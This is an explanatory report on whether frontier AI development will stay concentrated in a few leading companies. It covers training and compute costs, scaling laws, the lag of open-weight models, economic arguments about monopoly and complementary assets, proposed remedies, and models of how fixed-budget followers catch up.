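# Concentration of frontier AI development in a few companies, and whether breakthroughs will come from outside them

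## What frontier AI development is, and who counts as an outsider

Frontier AI development means building the most capable general-purpose AI models of a given time, which can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead it. Some lists also include Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Everyone else who develops AI is an outsider, from Amazon to a doctoral student with one graphics card.

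People who study the industry disagree about whether these few companies will keep their position and whether the next breakthrough will come from them. Much of the disagreement stems from how developers make a model and what each step costs.

### How developers make a frontier model

A model of this kind is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training sets those numbers. Developers experiment a great deal before any large training run. They train many small models, change one thing at a time (the network's design, the mix of text, the rule for updating the parameters) and keep the changes that lower the error. They also generate synthetic data, which is training material written by another model, and train whole models that they never release. Some of these experiments prepare for the large run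 and are usually called "derisking runs", according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power.

In pre-training, the big training run, the model predicts each next fragment of a word in an enormous body of text from what came before. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the predictions would have been slightly better. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably do what a user asks. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming jobs, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The company then runs the finished model for its customers, which engineers call inference, and every answer uses computing power too.

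The final training run, which produces the released model, takes a small part of the research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put it at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. They could compare this with two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, because both disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. These estimates are very uncertain. MiniMax's figure depends on a guess about one video model, and it drops to roughly 12% without that model family. The figures also measure spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation. Still, if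 experiments cost several times as much as the final run, a competitor who learns what worked can avoid much of the cost. Denain and Wu raise that possibility, but find three companies too few to tell whether followers really save this way.

Serving users took about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

### Measuring compute and progress

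Compute is the computing power that a developer uses to train, test and run models. Its basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as a multiplication, and the size of a training run is measured in total FLOP. In 2018, OpenAI published the calculation for its first GPT model: 8 chips × 30 days × 12 trillion operations a second per chip × 0.33 = 0.96 petaflop-days, or about 8 × 10^19 FLOP. The 0.33 reflects that the chips ran at about a third of their full speed.

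Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI does this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has a peak rate about 2.3 times as high, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A single H100 running at a third of its peak could repeat the training of the first GPT in about three days. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, most of them rented.

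A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how a model's error falls as training compute rises. The usual form is

L = E + a × C^(−b)

where L is the error in predicting text, C is the compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and researchers fit a and b to a series of small runs. With b at 0.1, for example, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the error above the floor. A developer can fit the curve on cheap runs and read off what an expensive one should achieve, provided the curve holds that far out.

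Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same capability with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which draws on more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023, estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every eight to nine months. Compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a single method cuts the compute needed for a given result. A method that needs a quarter as much compute as the old one has a gain of four. The same paper estimates that the gain from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is somewhere between 3 and 46.

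The range may be so wide partly because the gain varies with compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared small transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one step at a time. The transformer's gain was 7.9 at a loose error target and 29 at a stricter one, which takes more compute to reach. Methods whose gain grows with compute are called scale-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues infer that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than it has helped small ones. However, their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so their conclusions about frontier models are extrapolation.

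An open-weight model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Users can train it further on their own data, but they usually cannot rebuild it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the formal definition of open source and found that none included the description of training data that the definition requires.

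### The leading models in December 2026

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on 17 November, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The top two also lead Epoch AI's separate index. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

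Meta and xAI count among the leaders more for their resources than for their results. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) lists them and the three companies above as probably the five developers with the most compute, but not necessarily the five with the best models.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest open-weight model. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). This interval is called the lag, the time between a leader reaching a level of capability and another developer reaching it. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, is the best American open-weight model on Raschka's measure and had a lag of 175 days. Both figures compare only public models, and the leaders may have reached these scores earlier in private. Other strong open-weight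 developers include Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France.

Whether a model counts as "frontier" depends on the date. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when Moonshot first offered the model online on 23 October, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index. Less than four weeks later, newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places.

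### What outsiders have and lack

Makers of open-weight models come closest to the leaders, with strong researchers and good reasons to economise. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points to two methods from DeepSeek as signs of research talent, and suggests that a developer short of compute may try risky ideas that a leader, with far more money at stake in each run, would avoid. But a shortage of compute makes it harder to test whether ideas work at larger sizes and to serve customers. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in July 2026, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, explains that publishing the weights partly solves this problem, since other companies can then run the model on their own hardware.

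Amazon is an unusual case because it has ample compute but no frontier model. It is a hyperscaler, one of the handful of firms that own the largest data centres. In tests that Amazon (2026) ran on software tasks it had kept out of training, its model Ergo passed 65.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85.3%.

New laboratories have investors' money, no established product to protect, and often founders who gained their experience at a leading company. But they lack a large customer base to pay for the next training run. One example is Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2025. Its Inkling 2 Small model scored only four points below the 1,108 of Ergo, a model from the much larger Amazon, on a ranking of agent tasks (EconoTimes, *Amazon's Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108*, 2026).

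Universities and public bodies employ trained researchers, are free to publish and sometimes have a supercomputer. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public machines and released its weights, data and training code, which is more than most companies release. But academic work is usually done at a tiny scale. Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, worked with models of up to 29 million parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places its model in the three-trillion-parameter class, about a hundred thousand times larger.

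Many independent researchers start from somebody else's open weights. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, counts more than 170,000 models built on Alibaba's Qwen alone, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Adapting a model is cheap, but no individual can train a frontier model from scratch. Volunteer networks try to get around this by pooling many computers over the internet. However, large training runs need the chips to exchange results constantly, and internet connections are far slower than the cables inside a data centre.

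### Three senses of "breakthrough"

People use "breakthrough" in three senses, so the question of who will make the next one has no single answer. The word can mean a new idea, such as an untried network design; a first demonstration at scale, when somebody puts enough compute behind an idea to show what it can do; or a discovery made with AI, such as a mathematical proof that a model finds.

A new idea and its demonstration at scale may come from different people, years apart. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorts methods by whether they need a lot of compute to show their main benefits, and notes that researchers may often first find the ones that do in small experiments. Discoveries made with AI are also rather hard to attribute to insiders or outsiders, as when a mathematician who has never trained a model pays for access to a leading company's model and proves a theorem with it.

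The history of the transformer shows why the choice of definition matters. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the design at Google in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The leading translation systems of the time mostly processed a sentence one word at a time. The transformer instead relates every word directly to every other word, through a calculation called attention, and chips can work on all the positions in parallel. The larger version trained for three and a half days on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, using about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. On a standard English–German test it scored 28.4 BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's translation matches human ones, two points above the best earlier system, which had used more than three times the compute.

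The eight chips were only for the final run. According to the paper's note on who did what, one researcher evaluated "countless model variants", so the project as a whole took more computing. Google was also hardly an outsider in 2017, and it had plenty of money. The transformer is good evidence that a major idea can be shown to work cheaply, but it offers little evidence about whether people without money are the ones who have such ideas.

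OpenAI, by contrast, was then a small laboratory. It spent $11 million in its first year, mostly on salaries, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI experts' salaries are topping $1 million*. Its computing bill was about $30 million in 2017, and its president, Greg Brockman, projected in court testimony that it would be $50 billion in 2026 (Quartz, 2026). In June 2018 OpenAI published the first GPT, a transformer that it had trained for a month on eight chips to predict the text of a few thousand books and then adapted to particular tasks. The model beat the best earlier result on 12 of the 15 scores that OpenAI listed. This two-stage training was not new either, and OpenAI credited earlier work for it. OpenAI said in its announcement that there was significant room to improve the results with more compute and data. It then raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered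 GPT until GPT-5, which broke the pattern, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*.

Who gets credit for a breakthrough depends on whether the term means a new idea or the first demonstration of one at scale. The idea of the transformer came from Google, which was already rich and is a leader today. Much of the credit for first demonstrations at scale goes to OpenAI, which was an outsider when it began. But OpenAI could take part using a single machine, and demonstrations at scale have become far more expensive since then.

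### Four views, and where they part

Some observers expect the leaders to keep their advantages because compute, revenue and complementary assets (what a firm needs besides an invention to profit from it, such as data centres and customers) reinforce one another. Others think no lead lasts, because capabilities spread through publications, departing staff and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). A third group expects the next large advance to come from outside because the leaders depend too heavily on their present methods to risk new ones. Still others expect AI to take over AI research, which would widen the lead of whoever has the best models and the most compute to run them.

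These views part on questions of fact:

- How concentrated are computing power, models and sales, and is the concentration growing?
- How long do other developers take to match a leading model, and is the lag getting shorter?
- Who came up with the ideas behind today's models, and how much compute did they need?
- Do ideas that researchers find with little compute still work at large scale?
- What have the new laboratories and the volunteer networks achieved so far?
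- How much does AI already speed up AI research, and do the leaders gain more from it than everyone else?

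## The view that the leaders' advantages will last

Economists who expect the leaders to stay ahead begin with costs. A company pays to develop a model once, however many customers use it, and then pays comparatively little for each answer. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide these costs into a large fixed cost for pre-training, a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each field of use, and a low running cost for each query. They conclude that the market tends strongly towards concentration, although competition was fierce when they wrote.

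### Fixed costs and natural monopoly

An invented example shows how the costs work. A company spends $5 billion to develop a model and sells 10 billion units of use, each unit being a million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Running the model costs $2 a unit. The average cost of a unit is

average cost = development cost ÷ units sold + running cost

which comes to $0.50 + $2 = $2.50. A rival spends the same $5 billion but sells only 1 billion units, so its average cost is $5 + $2 = $7. If the market price is $4, the larger company makes $15 billion and the smaller one loses $3 billion.

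Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one company can supply it more cheaply than several can. In the example, one company could serve all the customers for $27 billion, whereas the two together spend $32 billion. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, an earlier draft of the same work, Vipra and Korinek (2023) found that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. They noted that a single producer would avoid the waste of training several large models for the same tasks, but would gain a good deal of power over its customers.

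If the rival can build an equally good model for a tenth of the cost, $500 million, its average cost falls to $0.50 + $2 = $2.50, the same as the leader's, even though it has a tenth of the customers. A company that runs somebody else's open-weight model has no development cost, so its average cost is $2. Economies of scale therefore protect a leader only as long as its model is expensive to match.

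The leader's advantage also depends on the running cost. If it were $20 a unit instead of $2, the leader's average cost would be $20.50 and the full-price rival's $25, which is 22% higher rather than 180% higher. Korinek and Vipra treat running costs as low, but serving users took about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025, so AI companies probably benefit less from scale than, say, a seller of ordinary software.

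A general-purpose model also brings economies of scope, meaning that one company can serve several markets more cheaply than separate companies could. Korinek and Vipra point out that the same model can edit text, plan a holiday, find errors in computer code and give health advice. A rival serving only one of those markets would have to recover the whole cost of pre-training from that market, unless it rented or downloaded an existing model.

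This reasoning applies mainly to breakthroughs that are first demonstrations at scale, because people can come up with a new idea or use AI to make a discovery without paying these fixed costs again.

### People, data and distribution

A newcomer with $5 billion still has to recruit researchers, who like to work where they have good colleagues and enough compute for their experiments. Entrants therefore often have to hire from the leaders and pay a premium. The same attractions also draw researchers away from universities, which train the next generation. According to figures that Korinek and Vipra cite, the share of AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022.

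Data has also become harder to collect. By one count, 79% of US news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-collecting software by 2024, and a company that starts now will find more sites blocked than OpenAI did when it started. Google and Meta have their own stores of text and video from services such as YouTube and Facebook. Synthetic data can fill some of the gap, but generating it requires compute, which is also scarce.

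Early entrants also tend to keep their customers. Products built on OpenAI's models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI in 2023, and OpenAI still led in users and revenue a year later, when several competitors had comparable models. In 2023, however, Vipra and Korinek expected first-mover advantages to last only for companies that kept spending heavily on products, marketing and distribution.

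Vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production, could strengthen these advantages. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, trains models on them and puts the models into Gmail and its office software. A company in that position can deny rivals chips or customers, and it can charge less because it does not pay a supplier's profit margin at every stage. Korinek and Vipra worried in particular that Microsoft, which was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also developing competing models, could use its position to "strangle" OpenAI. Two years later OpenAI was still one of the three leaders and Microsoft was not, so controlling an essential input had not put Microsoft ahead.

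### From one leader to fourteen companies, and back to a few

The obvious objection to Vipra and Korinek's argument is that other companies soon surpassed the original GPT-4. In September 2023, they described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By their count, 14 companies had models that surpassed the original GPT-4 by September 2024, and 16 did by November.

They took the count from a public leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers without a fixed answer key. The leading models were close together. The leaderboard's formula turns a gap of D points into a probability that people prefer the higher-ranked model:

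P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

OpenAI's best model was 37 points above Google's, which gave it a 55.3% chance of winning a comparison. Its chance against Anthropic's model, which ranked fourth, was 57.7%. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter.

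This partly fits the original forecast by Vipra and Korinek, who had expected intense competition behind the frontier. The 14 companies had passed the original GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and was by then 18 months old. But Vipra and Korinek had also expected very few companies at the frontier itself, and the narrow gaps at the top of the leaderboard were evidence against a single runaway leader.

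Korinek and Vipra still expected concentration, partly because the competition looked too costly to last. Prices barely covered running costs, which resembled what economists call Bertrand competition, where sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until prices barely exceed the cost of each sale. In the example above, a price of $2.10 would leave the larger company with $1 billion towards the $5 billion it had spent. Many online platforms went through a similar period of heavy losses before their markets "tipped", the economists' term for when most competitors give up and the survivors raise their profits.

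The other reason was the rising cost of staying at the frontier. If customers pay AI companies a total of $40 billion a year above running costs, and each company must spend $5 billion a year to keep up, eight companies can break even. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems roughly tripled each year. If the $5 billion triples annually while the $40 billion only doubles, five companies can break even after one year and three after two. If the $40 billion quadruples instead, ten can break even after one year. Korinek and Vipra considered it unclear whether costs or expected profits would grow faster, but readers could easily miss this uncertainty in their conclusion.

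They also compared AI models with the platforms. Network effects, which helped social networks dominate their markets, are weaker in AI because a person gains little when somebody else joins ChatGPT. Habit works much the same way in both markets, since users who are content with one product rarely try another. A company with better AI models can also use them to develop the next ones faster, an advantage the platforms didn't have.

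By December 2026 the market had not tipped to one company. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which Vipra and Korinek named as makers of the most capable models in 2023, were still the leaders. Within the group, Anthropic rose from fourth on one leaderboard in November 2024 to first on another index two years later. This record supports the prediction of a small group of leaders much better than the prediction of a monopoly.

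Several challengers have dropped out. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a well-funded startup, and paid $650 million for a licence to its technology. Amazon and Google made similar deals with the startups Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suggest that the growing cost of keeping up was a major reason for these deals.

### Complementary assets

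A leading AI company might keep its profits even if anyone could copy its model. The economist David Teece proposed in 1986 that an innovator's profits depend on how well it can protect its knowledge and on who controls the complementary assets needed to bring the product to market. For example, patents on synthetic insulin's formulation expired more than two decades ago, yet Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market through their brands and distribution.

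Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024), in *Old Moats for New Models*, apply this framework to AI. They think secrets and patents will not keep competitors out for long. Google published the transformer, for example, and employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Some knowledge, such as a feel for which training settings will work, spreads slowly because people have to learn it by working with those who have it. But Azoulay and his colleagues expect even this protection to weaken as more people acquire the skills.

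They put more weight on six complementary assets:

- the hardware and software for training
- the capacity to serve a model to many users
- procedures for safety and governance
- benchmarks for measuring models
- training data that is not public
- feedback from users that improves the model

Safety procedures can be a barrier because strict rules would favour companies that already have the staff and systems to comply. Azoulay and colleagues compare this with European privacy law, after which the market for web services became more concentrated. Benchmarks seem a weaker barrier, since universities and independent groups publish many of them and anyone can use them.

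A leak in 2023 gave some evidence about the two halves of Teece's framework. A week after Meta began taking requests for access to its Llama model, someone posted the weights on the web forum 4chan. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and elsewhere quickly built new models from them. By Azoulay and colleagues' count, 30% of the language models that startups and academic groups introduced by the end of the year used Llama or its direct descendants. Customers still kept adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

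Azoulay and colleagues conclude that secrecy failed but that the complementary assets may still have protected the leading companies. The leak was a weak test of the second point because Llama was clearly behind the frontier when Meta released it. Customers may have stayed with the closed models because they were better. A free model as good as the best paid one would be a stronger test.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures far better than earlier programs, but an academic group soon followed with a comparable model, RoseTTAFold. DeepMind had little besides the model itself to protect its lead, because the training data was largely public and the users were scientists who could run the software themselves. General-purpose models need far more compute and have to reach users with no technical skill, so outsiders are less likely to catch up there, though they still could if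 training becomes much cheaper.

The framework also leaves open which companies will benefit. If complementary assets decided everything, Amazon, with its data centres, customers and sales force, should be ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their computing capacity. Azoulay and colleagues allow that the decisive assets may not exist yet, in which case a few companies would still dominate the industry, but some of them might be new.

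### The contest over customers' knowledge

Companies are now competing for the knowledge inside their customers' businesses. Normal Tech's *Up the Stack* argues that AI laboratories are unlikely to earn lasting profits from models alone, and that their best chance is to become part of customers' daily operations and make it costly to leave. On this account, the leaders are trying to acquire the complementary assets they lack.

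In June 2026, Microsoft's chief executive warned in *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable* of a world in which companies hand over their value to "a few models that eat everything they see" (Nadella, 2026). He urged customers to keep their expertise in systems of their own. Each company would record how its staff work, write private tests of whether a model helps, and train models on tasks from its own business. Nadella's measure of success is whether the company can replace a general-purpose model without losing what its system has learned.

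In his essay, Nadella treats the leaders' dominance as a real danger but an unstable outcome, because "the political economy will simply not tolerate it". He also assumes that models can become interchangeable, in which case the companies that own the surrounding systems would hold the lasting advantages. That would suit Microsoft, which sells cloud services and office software to those companies. Battelle Media's *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?* (2026) describes the essay as a rebuke to OpenAI and Anthropic and suggests that Nadella also sees them as a threat to Microsoft.

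Nadella's essay is useful mainly for the test it proposes, which is whether large customers can change models in a few weeks. If they can, habit and switching costs protect the leaders very little. Nadella gives no figures on how many of them can.

### Revenue, compute and better models

The advantages may also reinforce one another. At a price of $4 a unit, the larger company in the example makes a profit of $15 billion, enough to develop three more models at the same cost, while its rival has to ask investors to cover a $3 billion loss. The profit pays for more chips, which allow more experiments and a longer training run. A better model attracts more customers, whose payments help fund the next model.

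Each step in this loop can weaken. Under the scaling law in the previous section, with the exponent b at 0.1, doubling the compute removes only about 7% of the error above the floor. Whether that improvement matters depends on the customer. A programmer who gives a model a day's work may pay a lot for slightly fewer mistakes, while someone who wants a summary of an email may not notice the difference.

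The lead that any one model provides also shrinks over time. If the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every eight to nine months, then after 27 to 30 months a follower can match today's best model with a tenth of the compute. The leader will have a newer model by then, so the loop continues only if customers keep paying extra for the latest one.

User data adds less to the loop than one might expect. Companies can train models on conversations with customers, but Korinek and Vipra do not consider these the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the company that is behind if the value of additional data falls quickly enough.

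The money doesn't have to come from selling AI, either. Investors paid for xAI's rapid rise, and Google can draw on its advertising business. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that large technology companies can afford years of losses, and that those with cloud businesses earn money whenever other developers rent their machines to train models. The loop is therefore safest for companies with a second source of income, and of the three leaders, only Google DeepMind clearly has one.

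### What a bust would do

A collapse in AI investment could strengthen the leaders, according to *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026). Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned in November 2026 that a bust like those in the railroad industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* describes more fully how this could happen. After the financial panic of 1873, bankers such as J.P. Morgan reorganised bankrupt American railroads into large systems, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track. But the tracks lasted for decades, and farmers kept using them to reach distant markets. Similarly, the telephone and internet companies that failed after 2000 left behind fibre-optic cable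 that online shops and video services later used.

AI chips age much faster. Kshirsagar puts their useful life at one to three years, so newcomers could not build a competitive business on the chips that a failed company left behind. Only companies with plenty of cash could keep buying new ones, and Kshirsagar names Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta.

Much depends on that estimate of one to three years. Apart from wear, an old chip still does the same calculations. It uses more electricity per answer than a new one, but a buyer who got it for almost nothing might accept that. Buildings and power connections last longer than chips. The weights of open models do not wear out at all, which is why Kshirsagar considers them the most likely thing of value for newcomers to inherit.

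A bust would also not necessarily favour today's leaders. Google is the only one of the four cash-rich companies that owns a leading developer. Other companies could absorb OpenAI and Anthropic. Wheeler's argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect fewer companies than to expect that today's leaders will be among them.

### Proposed remedies

Splitting up a leader would do little to reduce the fixed costs. If the larger company in the example became two, each with half the customers and its own $5 billion model, the average cost would rise from $2.50 to $3. Customers might still gain, since competition could push the price below $4, but the two companies would each be paying for the same work.

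Most of Korinek and Vipra's proposed remedies would instead make it easier to compete with the leaders or to switch away from them. Governments could create public datasets for training and in some cases require companies to share data. Common technical standards would let a business replace one model with another, much as Nadella recommends. Companies might have to disclose more about the design of their models, and outsiders could get quick access to the best ones. Authorities could examine partnerships and mass hirings as closely as mergers.

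If a few companies end up dominant anyway, Korinek and Vipra would borrow from the regulation of electricity and other utilities. A dominant provider would have to offer similar customers similar terms and could not favour its own products. As an example of the problem, they cited in 2024 OpenAI's decision to let selected companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, use GPT-4 before their competitors could. Ramzanali and Wheeler also focus on access in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* (2026), because they believe control of the infrastructure will determine who gets to build applications.

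All such rules may take effect too late. Baer and Wheeler (2026), in *Too little, too late*, argue that enforcement after the fact cannot keep up with technology markets. Even the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which sets obligations in advance, normally applies to a company only after it has met the criteria for three years. The best public model in December 2023 was still a version of GPT-4, and models have improved greatly in the three years since.

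Azoulay and colleagues suggest dividing up complementary assets or giving more companies access to them, though they expect strong political opposition. They see more hope in a "rogue" technology giant that gives its models away because this helps its other businesses or hurts its competitors. They had Meta in mind, but Amazon has a similar incentive to give away Ergo, since it can rent out the machines that run it.

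Some of these remedies conflict with other aims. Sharing user data can violate privacy, and privacy rules can strengthen the companies that already hold the most data. The conflict with safety is harder to resolve. Korinek and Vipra value open models for the competition they bring, but write that releasing them would no longer be feasible if they posed severe risks. They add that competition can tempt developers to neglect safety research, and that governments may at some point have to accept a less competitive market to prevent greater harm.

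## The view that capabilities spread and no lead lasts

The cost of matching a given model falls every year as chips and methods improve. People who think no lead lasts expect this cost to fall fast enough for other developers to catch up, however much the leaders spend. Their view concerns how long a developer keeps its advantage after being the first to demonstrate a capability at scale, not who will have the next new idea.

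### The "no moat" memo

Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, gave an early statement of this view in a memo he circulated in April 2023. He argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", the investor Warren Buffett's word for an advantage that keeps competitors out (Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*). The memo leaked a month later, and the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis published it while disagreeing with its argument (Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*).

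Sernau wrote a few weeks after the weights of Meta's Llama leaked, and he listed what volunteers had since done with them. One volunteer took a few hours on a single gaming card to train the model to follow instructions. The volunteer used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of extra numbers instead of all the parameters. This makes each update up to several thousand times smaller, and such an update cost about $100. Sernau concluded that Google had "no secret sauce", that small models would improve faster than giant ones, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was as good. He also argued that keeping secrets would not help, because Google's researchers kept leaving for competitors.

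Sernau's prediction about small models failed. He thought the best of them were already hard to tell from ChatGPT, partly because of a test in which GPT-4 graded the answers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, later ran models from that period through four tests of maths, programming and knowledge. On a scale where the period's best result is 100, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the standard ChatGPT model, scored 75.7. Llama 2, which was newer than anything in the memo and had five times as many parameters as the models Sernau praised, scored 39.9. The volunteers had cheaply adapted a model that Meta had paid to train, and today's best open-weight models are very large.

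The point about secrecy has held up better. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company jumps ahead with a new kind of model, others work out how it was done, and the gap closes within months. Sernau also named Meta the one clear winner because everybody was building on its model. But Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, reports that in October 2026 Meta kept its best model, Muse Wonder, closed and gave away another, and that it earns nothing directly from either.

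The first question is why followers would catch up at all. The remaining claim, about what customers will pay for, is the hardest to settle.

### A fixed budget against a growing one

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, give a mathematical reason for this view. They imagine two developers who each start with a training budget of $1,000. The leader multiplies its spending every year, while the other, whose models they call "meek", never spends more than $1,000. Both can buy newer chips and use the latest published methods.

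Suppose that methods improve by a factor m each year, chips by a factor h, and the leader's spending by a factor s. After t years the follower's effective compute (its compute multiplied by the gain from better methods) has grown by (m × h)^t, and the leader's by (m × h × s)^t. Putting both into the scaling law gives the difference between their errors:

gap = a × C₀^(−b) × [(m × h)^(−b × t) − (m × h × s)^(−b × t)]

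C₀ is the compute that both start with, and a × C₀^(−b) is the reducible error at the start, the part above the floor. In the scaling law that Gundlach and his colleagues use, $1,000 buys 10^20 FLOP and gives an error of 2.55. The floor is 1.7, so the reducible error is 0.85.

Suppose methods improve by a factor of 3 a year, chips improve by a factor of 1.4, the leader's spending grows by a factor of 3, and b is 0.154. The follower's effective compute then grows by a factor of 4.2 a year, and the leader's by a factor of 12.6.

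| Year | Leader's spending, as a multiple of the follower's | Reducible error left, follower | Reducible error left, leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 3 | 80% | 68% | 12% |
| 3.4 | 40 | 48% | 27% | 21% |
| 5 | 243 | 33% | 14% | 19% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 11% | 2% | 9% |

The gap in error widens for a little over three years and then narrows. By year ten the leader is spending 59,049 times as much as the follower, and its error is about 1.72 against the follower's 1.79. Halving the reducible error takes about 90 times the compute at any stage, but each halving removes less error than the one before. The gap narrows because the leader has less reducible error left to remove than the follower.

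Setting the rate of change of the gap to zero gives the time of the peak:

t = ln[ln(m × h × s) ÷ ln(m × h)] ÷ (b × ln s)

which here is 0.568 ÷ 0.169, or 3.36 years. The result is sensitive to b. At 0.1 the peak comes after 5.2 years, and at 0.057, an older estimate, after about nine. The height of the peak does not depend on b at all, so slower returns to compute make the leader's advantage last longer without making it larger. Gundlach and colleagues use slightly different values (2.8, 1.4, 3.57 and 0.155) and get almost the same date.

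The time to the peak is counted from when the follower's budget was enough for a leading model. They date that to 2017 for a budget of $1,000, so the peak would have come around 2020. For a budget of $25,000 to $50,000, which is what GPT-2 cost in 2019, the peak would have come in the early to mid-2020s.

The same formula also implies that the follower falls further behind in time, which is less favorable to this view. The follower progresses at ln 4.2 ÷ ln 12.6, or 57%, of the leader's pace. In year ten it reaches the error that the leader reached in year 5.7, so it is more than four years behind, and the lag grows by about five months every year. The two errors converge only because each year of lag makes less and less difference to the error. The measured lags of the best open-weight models are only months, which suggests that their makers are nothing like a developer on a fixed budget.

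Most people only want to run a model, not train one, and for them the gap closes much faster. Gundlach and his colleagues use the slowest of several estimates, in which the cost of running a model falls ninefold each year. At that rate, a user with a fixed budget can run a model nine times as large each year. A model that size would normally take 81 times as much compute to train, because developers increase the training data in proportion to the model's size. The user can soon afford the best existing model, if someone sells access to it or publishes its weights.

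They checked this against limited data. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the best models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens quickly drew closer to the best models at any price. When they compared models by number of parameters, a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow. The evidence that the gap narrows is therefore stronger for users with a fixed budget than for developers with one.

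### Bounded and unbounded measures

A small difference in error can still be a large difference in what a model can do. In July 2026 all three authors joined Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) on *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, which limits the original claim. The paper shows that whether the follower catches up depends on how one measures performance.

Fogelson and his colleagues prove that the gap between two developers on any bounded measure eventually shrinks to zero, provided that more compute never lowers the score. A bounded measure has a ceiling, such as the share of questions that a model answers correctly, which cannot exceed 100%. The length of the longest job that a model can finish, by contrast, is unbounded. In the proof, both developers' effective compute grows without limit, so both scores approach the same ceiling, however much faster the leader's score rises.

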